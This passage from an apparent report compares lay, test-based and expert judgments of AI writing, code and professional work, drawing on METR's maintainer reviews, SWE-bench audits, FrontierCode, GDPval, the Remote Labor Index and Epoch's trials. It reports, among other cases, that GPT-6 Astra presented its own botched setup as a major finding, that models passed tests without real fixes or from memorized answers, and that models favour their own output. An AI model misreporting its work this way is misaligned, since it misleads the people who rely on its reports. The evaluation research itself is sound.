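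Haverals and Martin measured the effect with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. 556 people each judged five pairs, choosing the version that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

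| Labels | People chose the AI version | AI models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, swapping the labels moved the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points, although the texts were the same. Some of this may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him and his translator, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin found much the same effect when they repeated the test with neutral labels, but they did this only with AI judges. It is therefore still uncertain how much the word "AI" alone affects people.

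People didn't always favor the text labeled as human. In the lipogram, a style that here meant avoiding the letter "e", GPT-4 broke the rule nine times. Only 39% of people chose its version with correct labels, and 18% did when the label said that Queneau had written it. Each of those groups had just over 30 people, so the drop may be chance, but the false label clearly didn't get most people to choose the faulty text. The AI judges chose it more often with swapped labels, 64% of the time compared with 29% with correct ones.

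The AI judges' reasons also changed with the label. They praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when the text was labeled as human, but some called the same words excessive when it was labeled as AI. In a second experiment with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the choice of text in about a third of 5,846 matched cases. Judgments of clarity were much steadier than judgments of vocabulary or adherence to a style's rules.

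People chose the AI version 7.5 percentage points less often when the texts were correctly labeled than when they were unlabeled. The same drop in Chakrabarty's experiment would remove general readers' preference for the prompted models, from 57% to about 50%, but leave the fine-tuned model ahead at a little over 60%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different texts and questions, and Chakrabarty's team didn't test labels.

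Even in a blind test, suspecting that a passage is AI-written can bias a reader as a label would. MFA-trained readers who recognized ChatGPT's style may have marked a passage down because they disliked AI rather than the prose. If suspicion hurt AI passages only about as much as a correct label did in the Queneau experiment, it would explain about a third of the experts' preference for human prose over the prompted models'. The true share could be larger, because professional writers may feel more strongly about AI than ordinary participants. Asking the judges afterwards which passages they had suspected would help separate their view of the writing from their view of AI.

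Wageman gives a reason to think that a label can reasonably change how someone judges a text. She reads partly to meet another mind, and she kept going with McCarthy's most confusing novels because she trusted that a person had meant something by the difficulty. She would take the same difficulty in an AI text for an error. Blind comparisons deliberately hide who wrote each passage, so they can show which passage people prefer as prose but not which book they would choose to read.

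## Code that passes its tests, judged by the people who maintain it

Few laypeople judge code, because most people who use a program never see it. The standard that AI code meets too easily is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results. The experts are a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept. In the main study comparing test results with maintainers' decisions, maintainers rejected most of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, but also about a third of the human-written ones.

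A test suite, like a lay reader, checks only some of what an expert would check. But developers who know the project usually write its tests, so code that passes has met part of the experts' own standard. Polished comments and confident explanations, which can sway a lay reader, don't affect the test results. Tests can also fail a good solution that a reader would accept, for example because of a function's name.

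### How SWE-bench Verified works

Someone who wants to change an open-source project usually sends its maintainers a pull request, which contains the proposed change (a patch) and a short explanation. A maintainer reads the patch and either asks for revisions or merges it into the project.

A unit test runs one piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. For example, a test of a function that converts degrees to radians might enter 180 and check that the result is π. The test would pass even if the project already had such a function and didn't need another.

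SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a benchmark made from old pull requests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch has to pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

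### Maintainers review the patches

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark's tests. It recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from earlier test runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

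The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches in private copies of their projects on GitHub, where they normally review patches. They weren't told who had written each patch. For each one, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They saw different models' attempts at the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient over the rounds.

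Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The main results assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The reviews differed from ordinary ones. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request, so METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI patches because nobody had told the models to write any.

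### What the human baseline changes

Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's score by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34% ÷ 68% = 50%, which means they accept its patches half as often as the previously merged human ones.

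After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 points below their scores from the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the average scores. If a share A of the models' attempts pass the tests and maintainers accept a share M, then:

A − M = 34.9 points

A − M / 0.68 = 24.2 points

This gives an A of about 58% and an M of about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. After adjustment, about four in ten of the AI patches that passed would still fail review, a share METR describes as "roughly half".

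The 68% is itself uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.07

The standard error is therefore about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The table shows how much the baseline matters if the other figures stay the same.

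| Human patches accepted | Models' adjusted score from maintainers | Gap below test score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 41% | 16 points |
| 68% | 33% | 24 points |
| 81% | 28% | 30 points |
| 100% (no adjustment) | 23% | 35 points |

Given METR's margin of error, the gap is between about 19 and 30 points. Including the uncertainty in the baseline widens this range to about 16 to 33 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of merged human patches, which is very unlikely given that they accepted 68% of those in the sample.

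The small number of maintainers is a bigger problem. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether the project has unusually high standards or the reviewer was unusually strict.

The baseline also compares people and models under different conditions. Human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. If comments let a model repair half of its rejected patches, maintainers would accept about 70% of the patches that passed the tests, slightly more than the 68% for human patches. METR expects that better prompting would also solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable work. Merge rates in live projects would reflect revisions, but also which tasks people gave to AI and which results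 they submitted.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers could reject a patch for not properly fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Better tests might have caught the first two problems, but unit tests mostly can't detect poor code quality, so adding more of them would not close the whole gap.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional ones were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

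GPT-5's code was considerably worse than the Claude models' code. The test results barely showed this difference, since maintainers reviewed similar numbers of passing patches from GPT-5 (61) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63).

Some of the rejected patches were nearly good enough. Counting patches that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable as successes cuts the unadjusted gap from 35 points to 24, so about a third of the gap came from patches that needed only a little more work. Some human patches also fell just short, since maintainers accepted 68% of them but rated about 85% as at least that close.

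### Whether the gap is growing

The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted scores from maintainers. The standard error is 5.5 points, so a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if the true rates were equal. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available on release. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainer scores rose faster. Five models are too few to show whether the gap between test and maintainer scores is growing.

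METR also converted the scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. The 8-minute figure seems to be based on unadjusted decisions, which treat a third of merged human patches as failures. Both estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

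Most of these tasks were small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. That 2025 study covered 18 tasks and one model, and had no human baseline. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, and authorship wasn't hidden from them. METR warns that the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. It suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes it less surprising that AI tools slowed open-source developers down in early 2025, which METR also found.

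### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because the tests often rejected correct patches. It had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details missing from the problem description. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, crash unless the solution has a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. One patch to the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, had fixed three issues. The problem description included only one of them, but the benchmark tested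 all three.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

Some models had seen the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of a problem. A maintainer reading a patch can't easily tell that a model memorized it.

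The faulty tests also affect METR's result, which assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a good patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to 22, and at 19% it would be about 12. The lower acceptance rate among AI patches that passed the tests, 39% against 68%, does not depend on the assumption about failed patches.

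OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Again, some tests were too strict, but others were too easy to pass. In 9.4% of the tasks, engineers judged the main fault to be that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes could pass.

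### Grading by maintainers' criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the criteria a good patch should meet.

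Some of the criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Failing the others, which cover things like style and readability, wouldn't necessarily prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Maintainers write the criteria, and software applies them. Unit tests check what the code does, and other programs check whether the patch changes more than it needs to. The grading system also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the bug. A language model assesses code quality and can adapt the unit tests when a patch uses a different function name, which avoids one of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. To find weaknesses in the grading, each task's author tries to get a passing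 score with a deliberately bad solution and checks whether the system wrongly rejects a good but unusual one.

One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning in a C++ program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. Users would see the correct message, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The task's author had made correct use of the function a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

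Models have scored much lower on FrontierCode than on benchmarks that use only tests. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro but 29.3% on FrontierCode, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The stricter standard accounts for only part of the gap, because these FrontierCode scores come from its 50 hardest tasks.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version with 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The new criteria also emphasize thoroughness more. For example, if an issue reports a bug that also occurs in a similar part of the code, the model should find and fix both instances.

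| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Fable's score comes from Anthropic's November launch, as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At its highest effort setting, Fable used more computing, at an average cost of $44.70 per task, but scored lower than at the setting below. The other scores come from Cognition, whose model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth of the eight models in its comparison. The company therefore doesn't seem to have designed the new version of the benchmark to favor SWE-2.

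The 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable's patches. Because a patch that fails a blocker scores zero:

score = share of patches that pass every blocker × average score of those patches

No patch can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable's patches passed every blocker. If the patches that passed scored 85% on average, about 58% passed.

The score also doesn't measure how Fable compares with human developers, because Cognition compared only models. Human patches would probably score well below 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project originally merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle problems in the original patches. Grading those original patches the same way would provide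 a useful human baseline.

### Telling AI code from human code

METR did not ask the maintainers to guess whether each patch was AI-made. It acknowledges that the maintainers might have recognized some AI patches by their style and some human patches because the projects already contained them. If they judged patches they thought were AI-made more harshly, or human patches they remembered more leniently, the measured gap between AI and human patches would be too large.

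An experiment with an early version of ChatGPT suggests that programmers can't easily recognize AI code. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) collected functions from public GitHub projects and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each from its written description. Developers then tried to identify the functions ChatGPT had written. They found this very hard without software to help them and relied mainly on style, the logic of the code and intuition.

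One of the pairs shows how code can pass for human work but not fit a project. Both Java functions look for a port number under three names. The human version returns it as text, while ChatGPT's converts it into a whole number and returns −1 if it finds nothing. Either could plausibly be a person's work, and the description doesn't specify text or a number. But if another part of the project expected text, that part would no longer compile with ChatGPT's version.

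Developers might identify AI code more accurately in complete patches, which contain more evidence than a single function. Reviewers who see AI patches every day may also have learned to recognize them, as the freelancers who edited AI prose did. Xu and colleagues' result, from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, doesn't establish whether METR's maintainers could identify patches by GPT-5.

ChatGPT's code did contain recognizable patterns. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) reports that software trained to detect it separated Python code by GPT-3.5 from human code with about 98% accuracy. Xu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT followed coding conventions more strictly than people, choosing descriptive names and declaring what type of data a function accepts. Detectors designed for prose missed these patterns. When the researchers tested six detectors on two pairs of functions, one labeled all four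 functions as AI-made and two labeled all four as human.

Many programs now have no single author. *Droid* (2025) describes research on code that people began and language models completed or rewrote, and notes that earlier work neglected AI code altered to look human.

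## Professional and research work graded by practitioners

Most office work has nothing like a test suite, so the people who do that kind of work or pay for it have to judge whether a sales quote or a product animation is good enough. Studies in which such people graded AI work have had very different results. In early 2026, professionals rated the best model's work at least as good as a human professional's in 74% of comparisons on the GDPval benchmark. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses a similar rule, the best model scored 4%, though the record has since risen to 41.3%. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI graded six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task.

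### GDPval's blind comparisons

For its *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. It selected occupations that involve mostly digital work and account for the most pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

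The published comparisons cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables. The process takes over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't alter the work itself, which could have recognizable traits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

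In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*), with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Some of the improvement may come from models with web access looking up what happened, because about 5% of the tasks require analysis of a period that is now over.

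Because these scores count ties as successes, 50% doesn't mean parity. If a share t of comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers would each get:

score at parity = (1 + t) / 2

With 14% ties, a model that wins as often as it loses has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above this parity point, winning more than twice as often as it lost. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it was below parity regardless of how many were ties.

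Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, κ is about 0.42, almost the same as for the MFA-trained readers judging prompted models' prose. Professionals judging a spreadsheet or a slide deck therefore seem to disagree about as much as writers judging fiction.

Appearance also influenced the professionals. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest in layout and formatting, GPT-5 was strongest in accuracy, and Claude scored higher overall. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares that appeared in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. A client would reasonably object to black squares, but Brand and Burnham say they don't know how OpenAI gets graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging superficial features.

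### What a lost comparison means

Work can lose to an experienced professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", where catastrophic meant something like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Another 23% favored the model's work over the human's, reversing the original verdict.

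GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If 29% of the deliverables that didn't win were unfit for use and all the winning ones were fit, about 18% of its work was unusable. The model therefore scores 39% if its work has to beat a professional's, but about 82% if it only has to be usable. The second figure is probably too high, because a deliverable can beat poor human work without being good enough to use.

A mixture of good and bad work is less useful than these figures suggest, because someone has to find out which is which. The paper estimates how long a task takes when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

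expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

Here w is the model's win rate. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a deliverable, while GPT-5 took about 4.5. The expected time with GPT-5 is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the professional, but using it saved only about 11% of the time. By the same formula, a model with a win rate below 28% wastes more time than it saves. The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and assumes the reviewer catches every bad deliverable.

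### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork. Brand and Burnham explain that raters had to be able to judge each project's result by looking or listening, so most of the projects are multimedia work. One asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. On average, the freelancers reported spending 29 hours on a project and billed their clients about $600.

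The AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Raters then compare its result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The original paper used three raters per project.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The best score was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. That November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If these scores cover all 240 projects, the highest number of successful projects rose from 6 to 99. The margin of error on 41.3% is about six points, so Fable's lead over the other two models isn't due to chance.

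The low early scores partly reflected the models' working conditions. At first, agents had one hour for projects that had taken people days, and they had little of the relevant software. Their desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable alternatives. In another setup, agents had to generate video with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled text. But these conditions don't explain most of the failures. After the benchmark's developers extended the time limit and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

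### Epoch's own work

Staff at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have tested whether AI could do their jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the institute does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

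Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. If the tasks and criteria were the same in both reports, Anthropic's new version improved greatly on this work and OpenAI's didn't improve.

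A model can have a high average score and still pass no tasks, because missing one criterion is enough to fail a task. For the same reason, an expert who checks 20 requirements can reject work that a lay judge accepts. If each task had ten independent criteria, a model that met 82% of criteria would complete about 14% of tasks without a fault, and one that met 65% would complete about 1%. To complete half the tasks without a fault, a model would have to meet about 93% of the criteria.

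Epoch also dropped chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The finding that no model passed any task therefore applies only to the remaining work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the pass rate will stay near zero however much the models improve.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. In the research tasks, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone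 who read only the write-up might have found this interesting, but a researcher who checked the setup would have seen that it was false.

When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it crammed in so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a simple chart. The model's graphic would have been no better if it had passed for human work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults can hardly recognize images by recent AI models. They are right 54% of the time for models released since 2025, compared with about 71% for early versions of Midjourney.

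Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that asks a model to choose between the model's draft and an employee's could therefore end up with the worse one. More capable models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

### Why a model can lead one ranking and trail in another

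Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Hong and colleagues suggest that such scores can be misleading because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Two models with the same index score could therefore differ a great deal in how well they do work that is hard to grade.

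However, Fable's 17-point lead on Epoch's work doesn't show that it is better at professional work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they consider it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards", but standards vary within an industry, and GPT-6.2 Astra didn't meet Epoch's.

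The choice of fields affects the results too. The strongest models in the original GDPval tests came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, and did much worse in some other sectors. Kan and colleagues left government out of their benchmark because they argue that a test of the best models should cover the work where those models will matter most, whatever its share of the economy.

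### Why the three designs disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the benchmark | Completed freelance projects | The institute's regular work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | – |
| Judge | A professional in the same occupation | Raters who take a client's view | The institute that needs the work |
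| Standard | At least as good as one professional's version | At least as good as the freelancer's version | Every criterion for an employee's work |
| Best result | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | No task passed; best average about 82% of criteria (November 2026) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use a relative standard, which is higher when the human work is better. Epoch's standard is absolute, because work passes only if it meets all the criteria. An absolute standard isn't always stricter, though. Being usable is also an absolute standard, and many of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost in GDPval would have met it. Epoch's result is severe because its criteria describe finished work that needs no correction.

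Some human work would probably also lose points if Epoch's staff graded their colleagues' work against the same criteria without knowing who had done it, as merged human patches did when METR's maintainers reviewed them. That human baseline would make the models' 65% and 82% easier to interpret.

The largest gap in scores was between two benchmarks that both use relative standards, so the type of standard can't explain it. In February 2026 the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although the rules for success were nearly the same. The difference must come mostly from the work and the tools. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, and most required images, sound or video, which models handled less well than text.

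On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But short tasks can still be hard. Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks that take professionals about two hours each, and the best score was only 30%. Its tasks come with many irrelevant files, such as documents from other clients' projects, while GDPval tasks supply only the material the model needs. An automated judge checks each APEX-Agents answer against a list of required facts.

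Patwardhan and colleagues tested whether this help matters by shortening GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. An employee often gets a request as vague as the shortened ones, but can ask questions and knows how the organization works. In METR's study and all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the model gets one attempt and no feedback. This removes much of what makes a job difficult, but it also means the model can't revise its work.

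An outside grader can compare two finished files but may not discover that an experiment behind one of them was badly set up. Epoch's staff would have to publish the result, so they have more reason to check and a better idea of what to look for. They also have their own preferences, and another institute might have liked the crowded graph better. Outside graders are therefore more useful for comparing models across many occupations, while the people who will use the work can better judge whether their own organization can rely on it.

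Research is the hardest kind of work to judge from the finished document, because much of the skill goes into choosing the question and noticing when a result is wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is different because a computer can verify that a proof is correct. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct.

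A proof in Lean begins with a precise statement of the theorem. Every later step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program rejects the proof if any step fails. Fluent writing can't make a false step pass, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The check is also much stronger than a software test, which covers only a few chosen inputs, because a proof covers every case the theorem describes.

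People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. This is fairly simple for the Riemann hypothesis, a short statement about where one function equals zero, but harder for a theory in physics, which needs many more definitions. In October, OpenAI released an AI-made proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the company had still not released the 1,147-page written proof. The theorem could therefore be accepted before most mathematicians could read an explanation of it.

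Many mathematicians think the main point of a proof is to explain. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) presents a talk on the field's goals and values that Tao gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

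The idea that mathematics should produce human understanding is much older than these proofs, so mathematicians did not invent it as a new standard once AI had met the old one. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, another Fields medalist, who wrote in 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding."

The Riemann proof shows that a proof can be correct and still be very hard to understand. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take 197 days. Within five days of its release, a 76,000-line version had appeared, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed. Both versions are correct, so a computer check can't distinguish between them, but a mathematician is much more likely to learn something from the shorter one.

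A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood would still be valuable, because mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and all of these would then hold without the assumption. To find out whether the proof had also advanced understanding, mathematicians would have to see whether they could explain its main ideas to one another and use them on other problems. They might well disagree, and no program could settle the question for them.

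## Prize juries and book buyers: what individual cases show

Judges in experiments know they are in a study, and often know that some of the work comes from AI. Most literary juries expect human writing, and their verdict decides who gets the prize money. An AI-made story that wins a prize has met the standard of a jury that was not looking for AI. But few cases are confirmed, and in several of those a person did most of the writing. In the best-known disputes of 2026, either the organizers found in the writer's favour or nobody has established how much the AI contributed.

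### Winners whose authors used AI

*Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list on James Yu's website, describes prizewinning works and how their authors used AI. The amount of AI varies enormously.

| Work and prize | What AI contributed | What the author did |
|---|---|---|
| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, AlphaPolis grand prize, 2025 | A large majority of the novel | Unclear |
| *The Land of Machine Memories*, Jiangsu second prize, 2023 | Title, prose, illustrations and pen name | Prompted the AI 66 times |
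| *Genome Tower*, Hoshi grand prix, 2026 | Apparently just the name of a fictional disease | Wrote the story |
| *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Unclear | Described the work as more like "choosing" than "writing" |
| *Erinnerung*, Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Initial material | Fixed pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and ending, added a gene-editing theme |
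| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About one page in 143 | Wrote the rest |

The AlphaPolis novel is the strongest case. It won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a fantasy contest run by AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher, so it succeeded with ordinary readers as well. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation, and changed its rules. The cancellation is poor evidence that the writing was bad, because AlphaPolis had already judged the novel good enough to win.

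The Jiangsu contest came closest to a planned experiment. The organizer invited Shen Yang to enter an AI-written story and didn't tell the judges. The story won second prize, but so did 17 others, and 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something. An entry picked at random would have had about a 45% chance of an award and a 9% chance of a second prize. The judges evidently thought the story was better than most.

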